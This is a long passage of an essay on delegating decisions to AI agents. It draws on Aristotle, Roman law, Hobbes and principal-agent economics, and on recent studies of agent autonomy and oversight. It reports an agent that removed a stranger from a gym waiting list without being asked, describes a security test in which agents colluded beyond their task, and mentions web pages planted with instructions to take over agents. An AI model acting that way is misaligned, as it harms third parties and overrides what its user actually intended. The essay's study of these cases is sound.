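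Collins and Thorne argue that models still lack knowledge that people pass on by talking. In the early days of one type of laser, scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one lead short, which was essential, though scientists could at first follow the practice without knowing why it worked. The explanation was published only later, so a model trained on the earlier literature would have had the circuit diagrams but would not have learned how to mount the capacitor.

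Collins and Thorne go further and argue that when language models seem to get cleverer, it is usually because people have written more about the problem or adjusted the model by hand, not because the model reasons better. This is plausible for a well-known puzzle whose solution has spread across the Internet, but it could not explain how a model solved a problem whose answer nobody had written down. They acknowledge that later developments could undermine their arguments, and observe that critics had declared most of AI's breakthroughs impossible.

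Their point about unwritten knowledge is more useful to someone booking a dinner. An AI agent may find her a quiet restaurant from what people have written, but nobody has written down that two of the six guests stopped speaking to each other after an evening at the restaurant with the best reviews. A human assistant in the same office might have heard about it. The agent can allow for the falling-out only if someone tells it, and she may not think to mention it until she sees the booking.

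She can also limit the agent with a fixed-rule device, such as a payment card with a £300 limit. The card will block payment for a more expensive dinner however good the agent's reasons for choosing it, much as the ignition sensor worked the same way whatever Latour's mood. It will also block the payment if a seventh friend joins and the bill, at £42 a head plus service, comes to £330.75, even though she would have been glad to pay it.

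## Acting through other people and organisations

Until recently, people could delegate a choice such as where to eat only to another person or an organisation, because a tool like a payment card can block a payment but can't choose a restaurant. Delegating to others is a very old practice, and philosophers, lawyers and economists have worked out in some detail what the delegate may decide and whom the decision binds.

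### Aristotle's shuttle

In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle divides instruments into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. He then imagines tools that work by themselves, like the legendary statues of Daedalus. He writes that if a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

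Power looms came to weave with very little guidance, but they didn't end slavery. Mechanised mills needed more cotton, and enslaved people in the American South grew much of it. A power loom also can't fully meet Aristotle's condition for doing without slaves, which was that tools could do their work "obeying or anticipating the will of others". A loom follows the pattern on its cards, but someone who asks an AI agent for "somewhere quiet" wants it to anticipate what she would choose.

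Aristotle qualifies the comparison with a shuttle. A shuttle makes cloth, whereas he says a slave's job is to help the master live. Making a dinner reservation is closer to this kind of service than to weaving.

Under slavery, masters and the law used people as instruments, forcing them to serve someone else's purposes instead of their own. Aristotle defended this by claiming that some people are slaves by nature, able to follow reasoning but not to reason for themselves. He reported that others already thought slavery was unjust and contrary to nature.

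Aristotle's own description of a household makes the defence hard to believe. He says that a master need only know how to order what the slave must know how to carry out, and that masters who can afford it leave the household to a steward while they do philosophy or politics. Stewards were often slaves. A steward has to deal with problems the master never hears about, which takes the kind of reasoning Aristotle said slaves lacked.

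A comparison between slaves and AI agents can therefore cover only what the master handed over and what he had to answer for. A program's thin agency doesn't show that it has purposes of its own for anyone to override.

### Trading through a slave in Rome

Wealthy Romans had social reasons to act through others. Aubert writes in *Productive Investments in Agriculture* that they used tenants and agents, free or enslaved, to have as little to do with productive work as possible. They sometimes put their profits into trade or moneylending, but did not want to advertise it.

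At first the law made slaves poor trading agents. *Agency of Persons Alieni Juris* (2020) explains that under the old civil law, a slave could make his master's position better but never worse. He could accept a promise on his master's behalf, but he could not buy or sell, because a sale creates duties on both sides. The rule protected masters, but a merchant had little reason to deliver grain to a slave if nobody had to pay for it.

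The praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, solved this by letting creditors sue the master. The emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of earlier legal opinions, *The Digest or Pandects* (1932) in Scott's translation, lists three grounds for a claim:

- The master had ordered the deal.
- The slave had used the proceeds in the master's own affairs.
- The slave had a *peculium*, a fund that the master had set aside for him to manage.

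The peculium could include land, goods, debts that others owed the slave, and even other slaves. The master could add to it, reduce it or take it away. A slave could have a peculium without a formal grant, but he could dispose of it freely only if the master had explicitly allowed it.

A creditor who relied on the peculium could recover no more than its value after the slave's debts to his master were subtracted. Suppose a slave runs a wine shop with a fund of 1,000 coins, and owes 300 to his master and 900 to a wine merchant. The merchant can recover at most 700 and loses the other 200, even if the master is rich.

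The slave's reason for making the deal also mattered. If he guaranteed another trader's debt as part of managing the fund, the creditor could claim against the fund, but if he did so as a favour, the master owed nothing.

In *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci describe the slave manager and his fund as a way of organising a firm, sometimes with several owners, between the second century BC and the second century AD. In about AD 222, Callistus, a creditor who had made a contract with a slave, asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue the slave's owner for more than the fund contained. In *Callistus's Case*, Zwalve treats this as a question about limited liability, which he considers the heart of business law.

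The peculium and the £300 card both limit how much a delegate can cost the person delegating. The card blocks purchases that are too expensive, whereas the peculium let the slave make a bad deal and protected the master by leaving the creditor with any loss above the limit.

The same legal texts show how completely the system treated people as assets. In one example, a slave's fund includes another slave worth five gold coins. The second slave dies, the first buys a replacement at the same price, and the jurist considers only how this affects the debt between the first slave and his master.

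### Author and actor

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gives a more general account of acting for someone else in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he borrows a word from the theatre and calls someone who speaks or acts for another person the "actor". The "author" is the person who owns those words and actions, much as someone owns a house. Authority is the right to do an action, and the actor gets it by commission from the author.

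An agreement that an actor makes with the author's authority binds the author as if he had made it himself, but only within the limits of the commission. For example, if the woman planning Friday's dinner asks a friend to book a table for six, the booking binds her. If the friend hires the whole restaurant instead, she isn't bound, and a restaurant that didn't check what the friend was allowed to do took that risk itself. If the friend only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the friend, because there is "no author but himself".

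This last rule works for a friend, who can pay, but not for a program. If an AI agent hires the whole restaurant without authority, Hobbes's rules leave the restaurant with the loss unless the law makes the user or the supplier pay. (Modern agency law is kinder to the restaurant in some cases, since it can bind a principal who let the agent appear to have authority.)

Hobbes considered lifeless things as parties that someone else can represent. An overseer can act for a bridge, and a rector for a church. A bridge can't authorise anyone, so the overseer's authority must come from the bridge's owners or governors. The chapter has no example of a thing that acts for a person.

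It does discuss people who cannot decide for themselves, such as young children. A guardian acts for the child, who becomes the author of those actions only if, once able to reason, the child judges them reasonable. The guardian decides what the child should have as well as how to get it. So other people were setting someone's ends, with or without that person's agreement, long before chatbots existed.

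Hobbes also explains how a crowd can act as one. Many people become a single "person" when they each authorise the same representative, who makes them one. If the representative is an assembly, the majority's vote counts as the vote of all. People who authorise a representative without limit own everything the representative does in their name.

### Artificial agents made of people

At the start of *Leviathan*, Hobbes compares the state to an automaton and calls it an artificial man, larger and stronger than a natural one. Runciman (2023) takes the comparison seriously in *The Handover* and argues that people have lived under artificial agents for centuries, in the form of states and corporations.

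Runciman thinks that Hobbes's state can act on a scale that no individual could manage, and that its machinery is meant to work even when a fool is in charge. He does not think it is a robot, because it has no body that anyone can touch. He does not think it is an artificial intelligence either, since Hobbes never said that the state had a mind and believed that groups tended to be more stupid than their members. The modern versions of both institutions, he adds, can be copied from one country to another. He calls the change they brought about the "First Singularity", after the futurists' name for a moment when machines transform human life.

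*Cyborgs Old & New*, a sympathetic review by Smith, concludes that people have already outsourced much of their decision-making to large, opaque, impersonal bodies. These bodies can make decisions that most of their members oppose. Suppose three directors agree that their company should open a new branch only if the site is good and the loan is affordable. One thinks both conditions are met, another thinks only the site is good, and the third thinks only the loan is affordable. If they vote on the branch itself, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the company opens the branch. Entering "person" or "firm" in a table of who chose the means can therefore hide that the procedure determined the outcome.

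Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, thinks the central flaw in comparing AI with states and corporations is that they consist of people and can't exist apart from them, whereas AI increasingly can. Runciman partly concedes this, saying that states and corporations have not so far fully escaped their human origins and make-up, but he fears that AI may help them do so.

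Donoghue's objection is strong. When a ministry applies a harsh rule, a clerk has to open the file and an official has to sign the letter. Either can notice that the result is absurd, refuse to go on, or tell a newspaper. If software takes over those jobs, the ministry loses these chances to stop, even if the rule stays the same. But the people in an organisation are a safeguard only if they are free to object. Runciman's own examples include the enslaved builders of the pyramids and the migrant workers who built Qatar's World Cup stadiums, who supplied the labour for projects that others had decided on.

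Someone whose application the ministry has just rejected may find the difference hard to see. She can't easily question the decision, and no individual will admit to having made it. Runciman is right that people had this experience before there were computers.

His comparison works less well for responsibility. The Irish Times (2023) quotes his conclusion that the modern world was made possible by collective bodies that can both decide and "carry responsibility for those decisions". A company can own property, pay compensation and still owe a debt after every director who agreed to it has left. An AI agent can make decisions, but it has no assets of its own to pay compensation or debts.

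Writers also disagree about whom these artificial agents serve. Runciman says that people built them for convenience, to live safer, healthier and happier lives. Donoghue replies that power shapes states and profit shapes corporations, and Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, complains that Runciman's book ignores the state's inequities. According to Business Standard, the historian Jill Lepore instead contrasts the liberal nation-state with an "Artificial State", in which machines made by corporations rule people.

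### The principal-agent problem

Economists have a narrower concern, which is that a principal relies on an agent who knows more about the task and has somewhat different interests. The agent may choose what suits him without the principal being able to tell. For example, an assistant might book a restaurant near his own flat and truthfully say that it has good reviews.

The problem arises only when both conditions hold. If the assistant wanted what she wanted, it wouldn't matter that he knew more, and if she knew everything he knew, she could overrule him whenever their interests diverged. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) mentions several things an agent might want for himself, including perks, a better career or a project that takes less work. A program that wants none of these can still choose differently from the user if its developers trained it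 on other people's tastes, or if its supplier earns a commission from certain restaurants.

Checking the agent more often works in some cases where everyone knows in advance what the agent should do. An employer who audits the accounts more often, for example, gives an employee more reason not to embezzle. Aghion and Tirole study cases in which someone has to find out which choice is right. In those cases, a boss who looks into everything herself can discourage the agent from looking into anything.

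### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have rights over a company's board, but the board may follow its top executives, who in turn often approve whatever their divisions propose, because the people with the right to refuse at each level lack the information they need to use it.

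The central trade-off is easier to see in a simplified version of their model, in which each side puts a fixed amount of effort into getting informed. Suppose the woman planning dinner uses a human assistant. Some restaurants are excellent and others are awful, but they all look alike until someone investigates. She learns everything she needs to know about them with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. He does the same with probability e, independently of her. The restaurant she would like best is worth B to her. The one he would choose is worth aB to her on average, where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests agree.

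If she keeps the right to decide, she picks her favourite whenever she is informed. When she isn't informed but he is, she accepts his suggestion, because it is worth something to her and a random choice might be awful. On average, this gives her

EB + (1 − E)eaB.

If she gives up the right to decide, he picks his own favourite whenever he is informed. When only she is informed, he takes her suggestion. On average, this gives her

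eaB + (1 − e)EB.

Now let B = 100, a = 0.8, E = 0.3 and e = 0.9, so that he is much better informed than she is and his taste suits her fairly well.

| Who is informed | Probability | Worth to her if she keeps the right | Worth to her if she gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.27 | 100 | 80 |
| Only she is | 0.03 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the assistant is | 0.63 | 80 | 80 |
| Neither | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
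| Average | | 80.4 | 75 |

She does better by keeping the right to decide, by 80.4 to 75. Who has the right makes a difference only in the first row, where both are informed and want different things.

She has formal authority in every case, but the assistant in effect decides in 63% of them. She makes an informed choice of her own in 30%, and nobody books anything in the remaining 7%. An app that asks its user to confirm before it books gives her the same kind of formal authority, but she will usually confirm unless she has looked at other restaurants.

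So far, getting informed has taken her no time or effort. If it takes time or effort that she values at 10, keeping the right to overrule him and looking is worth 80.4 − 10 = 70.4. If she keeps the right but never looks, she accepts his suggestion whenever he has one, which is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, so she does slightly better by never looking. He then decides every booking that is made, and her right to overrule him is worth nothing, since she would also get 72 if she gave it up.

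She has less reason to look when the assistant is better. If he were informed only half the time, looking would add 18 to the value of her dinner, more than the cost of 10. With e at 0.9, looking adds only 8.4. So people who stop checking a competent delegate may be using their time sensibly rather than being lazy.

But the calculation assumes that she knows how good the assistant is and how closely his interests match hers. Suppose she switches to an app, and commissions from restaurants gradually reduce a from 0.8 to 0.4. Never looking is then worth only 36, while looking is worth a net 45.2. A user who had stopped looking would discover this only through a series of disappointing dinners, which she might blame on bad luck.

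Time pressure has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that the less time a principal has before an opportunity disappears, the less she will investigate, and that if she trusts the agent enough she won't investigate at all. Their example is external examiners who see a thesis only when it is finished and usually have to accept it. Someone using a booking page that shows only two tables left is in much the same position.

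### Does being trusted make software try harder?

If effort is fixed, the principal is never better off giving up the right to decide. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, she can benefit from doing so because the agent chooses how hard to work. If she might overrule him, he gains less from finding a good project, so he puts less effort into looking. Giving up the right removes that risk, so he looks harder.

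Even a small effect can change the result. Suppose the assistant is informed with probability 0.9 when he has the right to decide, but only 0.8 when he expects her to interfere. Keeping the right is now worth 30 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 80 = 74.8, and giving it up is still worth 75. Delegating is therefore worth slightly more, although he will sometimes choose a restaurant that she wouldn't have picked.

In their model, a firm even does best by giving each boss more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise. A boss can break a promise not to interfere, but an overloaded boss has little time to interfere, so her subordinates have more reason to show initiative.

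Probably none of this carries over to software. An AI agent doesn't get discouraged when its user rejects three restaurant suggestions in a row. How thoroughly it searches depends on how its developers built it and how much computing someone pays for. If it stores the user's corrections and uses them next time, overruling it may even improve its later suggestions. Someone who runs ten AI agents at once is as overloaded as a boss with too many subordinates, but she has no reason to expect the agents to show more initiative as a result.

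Unlike the program, its developers respond to incentives. They might work harder on a product if they knew customers would follow its choices, but they might also work less hard, or sell its recommendations, if they knew customers never checked. Aghion and Tirole's argument doesn't settle which is more likely, because in their model the agent who searches is also the one who benefits from getting his way.

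Another of their reasons for delegation depends on the agent's own wishes. Employers let staff decide things that matter to them but not to the firm, such as how they dress, because this makes the job more attractive and the firm can pay less. This reason doesn't apply to a program, which needs no incentive to take the job.

Both reasons for giving up the right to decide are therefore much weaker for an AI agent than for a human one, even without counting the value that people in experiments place on deciding for themselves. But the reasons for keeping the right and not using it are just as strong, since the agent may be better informed and the user may be busy.

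In one of Aghion and Tirole's intermediate arrangements, the agent acts without asking first, and the principal can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost. This may suit AI agents better than either extreme. The woman might let her AI agent book the last table for six on Friday at a restaurant that charges £60 to cancel. She would cancel if the restaurant served only fish, but not if she merely preferred the one next door. She doesn't risk losing the table while she decides, but she still has to read the confirmation in time to cancel.

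## How an AI agent acts on a person's behalf

A woman asks an AI agent to book somewhere quiet and not too expensive for six on Friday evening, and tells it that one guest does not eat fish. The agent books the last table at a restaurant. She specified nothing else, so every other detail of the booking had to come from a source other than her. She can reverse the decision for £60, but only if she notices that one was made.

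### From a sentence to a booking

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it. The model can only produce text. The program gives it the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as a web search, a calendar and a booking form. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, in the programming sessions it analysed, each instruction to the company's coding agent, Claude Code, led to about ten actions on average and sometimes over a hundred.

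For the dinner, the steps might look like this:

| Step | A choice the request leaves open | What may fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | Does "evening" mean six o'clock or half past eight? | Training, or a stored note of when she usually eats |
| Planning | How many restaurants to compare, and where to look | Training and the developer's rules |
| Acting | Which name, telephone number and room to put on the form | Stored facts about her |
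| Observing | Whether a restaurant is quiet | Reviews and the restaurant's own description |
| Revising | If half past seven is full, a different time or a different place? | Training, or a rule to ask her |
| Reporting | Whether to mention that half past seven was full | Training and the developer's rules |

Training supplies most of what she would call common sense, for instance that people who mention a guest's dislike of fish usually want a menu with other options, rather than a restaurant that serves no fish. The developer adds its own rules to her request, usually without showing them to her. Under these rules, the agent might have to try a particular booking service first, or ask before it pays a deposit. Stored facts save her from repeating herself, but they go out of date. If the agent has kept her £300 limit from an office party, it will apply the limit to a birthday too.

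The text an agent reads during a task is the least predictable influence on what it does. If a restaurant's page describes the place as an oasis of calm, the agent can't visit to check. Some pages also contain instructions planted to take over any agent that reads them, which Tomašev and colleagues call "agent traps" and list among the threats to delegation. The model receives both her request and the restaurant's page as text, and how well it can tell an instruction from a description depends on its training and the surrounding program.

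An agent is most likely to decide something she cares about in the revising step. If no quiet, affordable restaurant has a table at half past seven, the agent has to give up one of her wishes, and she never said which. Some of her friends may have children to put to bed, in which case eating at six o'clock would spoil the evening more than a noisy room would.

An agent can also leave a choice to the person by asking, provided it recognises that there is a choice to make. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at why Claude Code stops to consult its user. In 35% of cases it was presenting a choice between approaches, in 13% clarifying a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% seeking approval before acting. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may still ask at the wrong moments.

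### The gym class

In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported a case in which an agent failed to raise a choice with its user, and the choice affected a stranger. The user, Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. He had been trying out OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks through its user's accounts. His copy ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models, which Willison (2026) identifies as Opus 4.6. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he found booking his morning workouts a chore, so he gave the job to the agent.

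A few minutes later the agent told Andrew it had found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Press accounts differ on whether it made such bookings or only offered to. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to the Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent replied that it had removed the person in first place to test whether the booking system would let it, and that Andrew was now third.

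Andrew told the agent to undo this. It replied that it could not restore the other customer, who would have to rejoin the list, and said, "I should have been more careful" (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*). Andrew then had it draft an email telling the software's supplier about the fault. He said afterwards that he had never intended to cancel anyone's spot (SigmaLive, *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*).

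Andrew had asked a question, but in everyday English "can you move me up?" is often a request, like "can you pass the salt?", and an agent that took every such question literally would be tiresome. So the agent had to guess whether he wanted information or action. It also had to guess which methods he would accept, because he had never said that other people should keep their places. The action did not achieve what he had asked about, since he was still two places from the top.

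A human assistant would probably have supplied the missing condition without noticing. She has stood in queues since she was a child and knows that the person at the front wants the class too. She would most likely have rung the gym and told Andrew he would have to wait. If she could have deleted a stranger's place, she would have expected the gym to find out and blame her or Andrew. Some less scrupulous assistants would have invented a bad back to get him in, but they would usually know that their employer might object.

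The model may still have known that pushing in is unfair. Its training text must contain a great deal about queues, and if Andrew had asked whether it was fair to delete a stranger from a waiting list, it would very likely have answered no. The agent's apology is weaker evidence of this, because apologies commonly follow complaints in the text that models learn from. The agent called the cancellation a test. It may have been acting as software testers do, trying things to see what happens, because its recent text was all about how a booking system works. But the waiting list was real, so the test harmed the stranger as much as a deliberate cancellation would have.

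IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* points out that the weakness was in the gym's software, which did not enforce the limits shown on its website. Members had needed no rule against removing one another, because the website presumably had no button for it. A booking script of the kind described earlier would have filled in the usual form and failed. People leave many conditions unstated because the usual way of doing a task makes them impossible to break, but an agent that finds another way may break them.

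### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and living things), gave the classic warning about such cases in a 1960 article in *Science*. He was writing about machines that learn, such as a program that had come to beat its author at draughts. Wiener argued that if people use a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for them to step in before it has finished, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want.

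The part about stepping in fits the gym case well, because Andrew learned of the cancellation only when nobody on his side could reverse it. The part about purpose needs adjusting, because he did want to move up the list, but that purpose left out other things he wanted, such as not harming strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, classed the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The security writer Bruce Schneier had used a similar story in his talks as a hypothetical, with the AI as a genie that grants wishes too literally. Schneier (2026) notes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that it has now happened.

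Nobody can follow Wiener's advice by writing longer instructions. Andrew could have added "without removing anyone", but he would also have needed "without lying to the staff", "without using another member's account" and many other conditions. Language models improve on the machines Wiener knew because they start with much of what people usually mean. But a customer can now give a machine its purpose without anyone testing it, whereas engineers used to put the purpose in and could test it before anyone relied on the result.

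What the agent can do then matters more than how the user words the request. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the risk comes mainly from people giving more consequential permissions to increasingly capable systems, and much less from machines developing their own intentions. This describes the gym case better than the headlines about a rogue agent do, although Andrew had given permission only in a loose sense. He let the agent use his account, and the gym's faulty software turned that access into power over other people's bookings without either of them knowing.

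### Beside a thermostat and a human assistant

The earlier table put the AI agent next to the human assistant because both choose how to achieve a goal, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Fixed-rule device | Human assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, at one task | Minutes to days | Often finishes before the user looks |
| Copying | Many identical units, each with one narrow job | None | Any number of copies with the same tendencies |
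| Shared background | Only what designers foresaw | Upbringing, the workplace, gossip | Wide written knowledge, little about the user's own circle |
| Personal stake | None | Pay, reputation, conscience | None that anyone has established; its provider has one |
| Ability to refuse | Only a preset lock | Can object or resign | Can refuse where training or rules lead it to |
| Loyalty | To its settings, which the maker may influence | To the employer, with interests of his own | To the user's instructions, within the provider's rules |

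A fault can do more harm in an AI agent than in a human assistant, because many people may use copies of the same agent. A gym member's pushy human assistant takes a place from one stranger, but if thirty people on the waiting list use the same AI agent and all ask to move up, the agents may spend the night cancelling the places of one another's users. Mollick (2026), in *Agency and Agents*, describes a security test at OpenAI in which hundreds of AI agents left notes for each other, pooled their findings and joined in an attack on another company, which was not part of their task. The gym case involved only one agent, and nothing similar happened there. However, a developer can correct a fault in every copy at once, which no employer can do with a staff of human assistants.

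AI agents can refuse to do what their users ask. *A Penny for Your Prompts (2026)*, a study of people who use AI to answer paid surveys, tested three browser agents, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, in February 2026. The agents sometimes refused on ethical grounds to fill in a survey meant for people. They were less likely to finish when instructed to evade detection, apparently because the wording drew attention to why surveys need authentic answers. Claude finished three attempts under those instructions, and Perplexity only two.

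Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless expect agents to object too rarely, because developers train them to follow instructions and they tend to agree with their users. In management research, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of orders they carry out without thinking them over. For current AI systems, Tomašev and colleagues say, the zone covers any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. Removing a stranger from a gym class fell inside the zone, while faking a survey fell outside it at least some of the time. A person's objections depend on conscience and circumstances, so a good human assistant might object to a request that no rule mentions.

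Loyalty is also harder to judge in an AI agent than in an employee. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents (2026)* describes people discussing an AI agent that would represent them in decisions about household energy. Most liked the idea, including one who could not understand energy tariffs and was happy to let AI find the best one. But they worried about who would supply the agent and were wary of one from an energy company. At the start, all of them preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, though some thought they might give it more freedom as it earned their trust. The researchers deliberately chose people who already used AI tools, so the general public may well be more cautious.

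A human assistant can also have mixed loyalties, for instance if a restaurant pays him commission, but he makes that arrangement himself and it affects only one employer. Komaitis and Chowdhury note that companies typically build and manage AI agents, unlike human ones. A provider that prefers certain restaurants can build that preference into every customer's agent, so customers won't discover it by comparing their agents' recommendations.

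Shops and websites also have an interest in how agents act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index (2026)*, a survey of the safety features of agents on the market, records that Perplexity's agents ignore websites' rules for automated visitors, and that the company has defended this by saying that they "work just like a human assistant". Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself. The comparison doesn't help Perplexity much against that complaint, since an assistant who rings a shop for an employer will usually say so if asked.

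### How much autonomy

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish four ways of using AI, in order of increasing autonomy: as a tool, an interactive assistant, a collaborator, or an autonomous system with limited oversight. In the dinner example, the tool sorts restaurants by price when she presses a button. The interactive assistant answers her questions and suggests three places, and she books one. The collaborator searches and prepares the booking while she adjusts the time and strikes names off the list. The autonomous system books a table and tells her afterwards.

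The same errand can move between these levels in a few minutes. Much depends on whether the software stops for approval before the step that commits the user. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, ChatGPT Agent has approval gates for sensitive operations, whereas Comet goes ahead once the user has started it. The index rated Comet at L4 to L5, higher than any other product it covers, and found no published safety evaluation of it as an agent.

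A single scale of autonomy mixes up how much an agent can affect with how closely people supervise it. A thermostat runs for years without supervision and can do little harm beyond a cold bedroom or a high bill, while an agent that can empty a bank account can do serious harm even if it asks before every payment. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Stein, Cihon and colleagues) therefore scores impact and oversight separately. It does this by inspecting the code that runs the agent, which is cheaper and safer than testing the agent in operation. But nobody could have predicted the gym incident from OpenClaw's code alone, because a large part of the agent's impact came from a fault in someone else's software.

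In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang instead defines a product's autonomy as how long it can run with minimal human intervention. This is easy to measure, but the thermostat would again score far higher than any AI agent, so duration is useful only for comparing systems that have similar choices to make.

### What people hand over and how closely they watch

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of agents doing general errands, and it uses Perplexity's records of its Comet browser. According to The Indian Express, it covered hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions between July and October 2025. It counted an interaction as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application, which excludes ordinary searches. Of the agentic requests, 55% were for personal use, 30% for work and 16%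 for education. The tasks were mundane, such as editing documents, looking for products and changing account settings.

These users had chosen a new product, so they were probably keener on technology than most people. The records also show only what they delegated, not what they refused to delegate, so it is unclear whether a person who let Comet look for shoes would let it choose a school. The same newspaper cites research from the Wharton business school in which people were most willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy. They saw little point in having an agent with too little autonomy, but felt they had lost control when it had too much.

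Evidence about how people supervise agents comes mostly from programmers. Anthropic studied Claude Code, which by default asks its user to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had been through 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users no longer approve every step but intervene when something looks wrong.

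This is plausible, since a user who has to approve each action can say no and rarely needs to interrupt. But the figures don't show that people are watching during the other 91% of turns, because a user who reads every line and one who isn't watching can both go without interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who found the agent useful enough to keep using. Their trust could be sensible and still leave the agent with real authority over most of the details, much as with the well-informed assistant in the previous section's calculation.

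Most turns are short enough for a user to sit through easily, with a median of about 45 seconds. By January 2026, only the longest one in a thousand lasted much more than half an hour. Turns that rare had lasted under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Agents that make restaurant reservations were an example of low autonomy because they tend to follow explicit instructions, so the woman who leaves the choice of restaurant to her agent is giving it more freedom than usual.

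The last figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts actions rather than errands. If an agent reads 124 pages and then sends an email that nobody can recall, only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but the errand as a whole can't be undone. Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Claude itself made all these classifications, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not check them against the underlying data.

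The company's later study examined who made which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and divided them into planning (including what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (such as which files to change and what code to write). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

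In these sessions, people often decided "which approach to take" themselves and left the smaller choices within that approach to the AI agent. Choosing an approach is a choice of means, so the earlier table was too simple in assigning the choice of means to the agent alone. The agent also made about 30% of the planning decisions. Some of these may have been about what the finished work should be, but the published average doesn't separate them from decisions about method.

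People who knew their subject got more work out of each instruction. In sessions that the classifier rated expert, an instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five in novice sessions. Novice sessions reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, so the gap probably isn't due to experts choosing easier tasks. But part of it may be circular. The classifier rated expertise partly on how precisely people gave directions and what they asked the agent to verify, and someone who asks for tests is more likely to end up with a test that passes.

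*The Shift to Agentic AI (2026)*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes software as a field where results are comparatively easy to verify. A program that fails its test produces an error message straight away, whereas a person may not discover that an agent chose a bad restaurant until they eat there. *How are AI agents used? (2026)* adds that existing research concentrates on American platforms. The 400,000 sessions also leave out agents that run without anyone at the keyboard, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity.

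### Rules for handing work to software

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework with five requirements for deciding what to delegate to an agent and on what terms. The delegator should keep assessing whether the delegate can do the task, be able to change course midway, and be able to see who did what. Markets should match tasks to agents on a large scale, and the network should keep working when some of its parts fail. They have in mind long chains in which agents hire other agents, but several of the ideas also apply when one person delegates a single errand.

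They ask the delegator to consider the features of the task before choosing how much freedom to give. Reversibility and verifiability both matter for the dinner. An agent can draft an email freely because a draft can be undone, but it should need approval to send one. A task is verifiable if the delegator can easily check the result. When a result is too subjective or too hard to check, they recommend splitting the task until each piece can be checked. The agent can show that a restaurant seats six, costs less than £300 and has dishes without fish. Whether the evening will be pleasant can't be split into checks like these, since a restaurant can pass them all and still be dreary. For highly subjective tasks, they accept that a person has to specify what is wanted and respond to successive attempts.

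Supervision can cover only the outcome or also the steps along the way. Checking the steps takes more resources, so they reserve it for long or critical tasks and for those in which the method matters as much as the result. Checking only the outcome can miss problems even in a task like a gym booking, where it seems sufficient. If Andrew's agent had reported only that he was now third on the list, he would have had no reason to suspect anything.

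They also want an agent to have only the access its task requires, and in risky fields only for as long as the task lasts. Access should depend on the operation as well as the account, so that an agent can be allowed to read a database but not change it. An agent that delegates part of the job should pass on only the access that part needs, so whatever looks up the opening hours never receives the user's payment card.

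An agent should also ask for explicit confirmation before it does anything irreversible. But people stop reading these requests when they come too often. Tomašev and colleagues call this alarm fatigue, and the programmers who switched to automatic approval may have been avoiding it. They propose letting routine steps through and demanding more attention when the stakes or the uncertainty rise. They would even let very simple tasks bypass the framework, because the overhead of the checks would exceed the value of the task.

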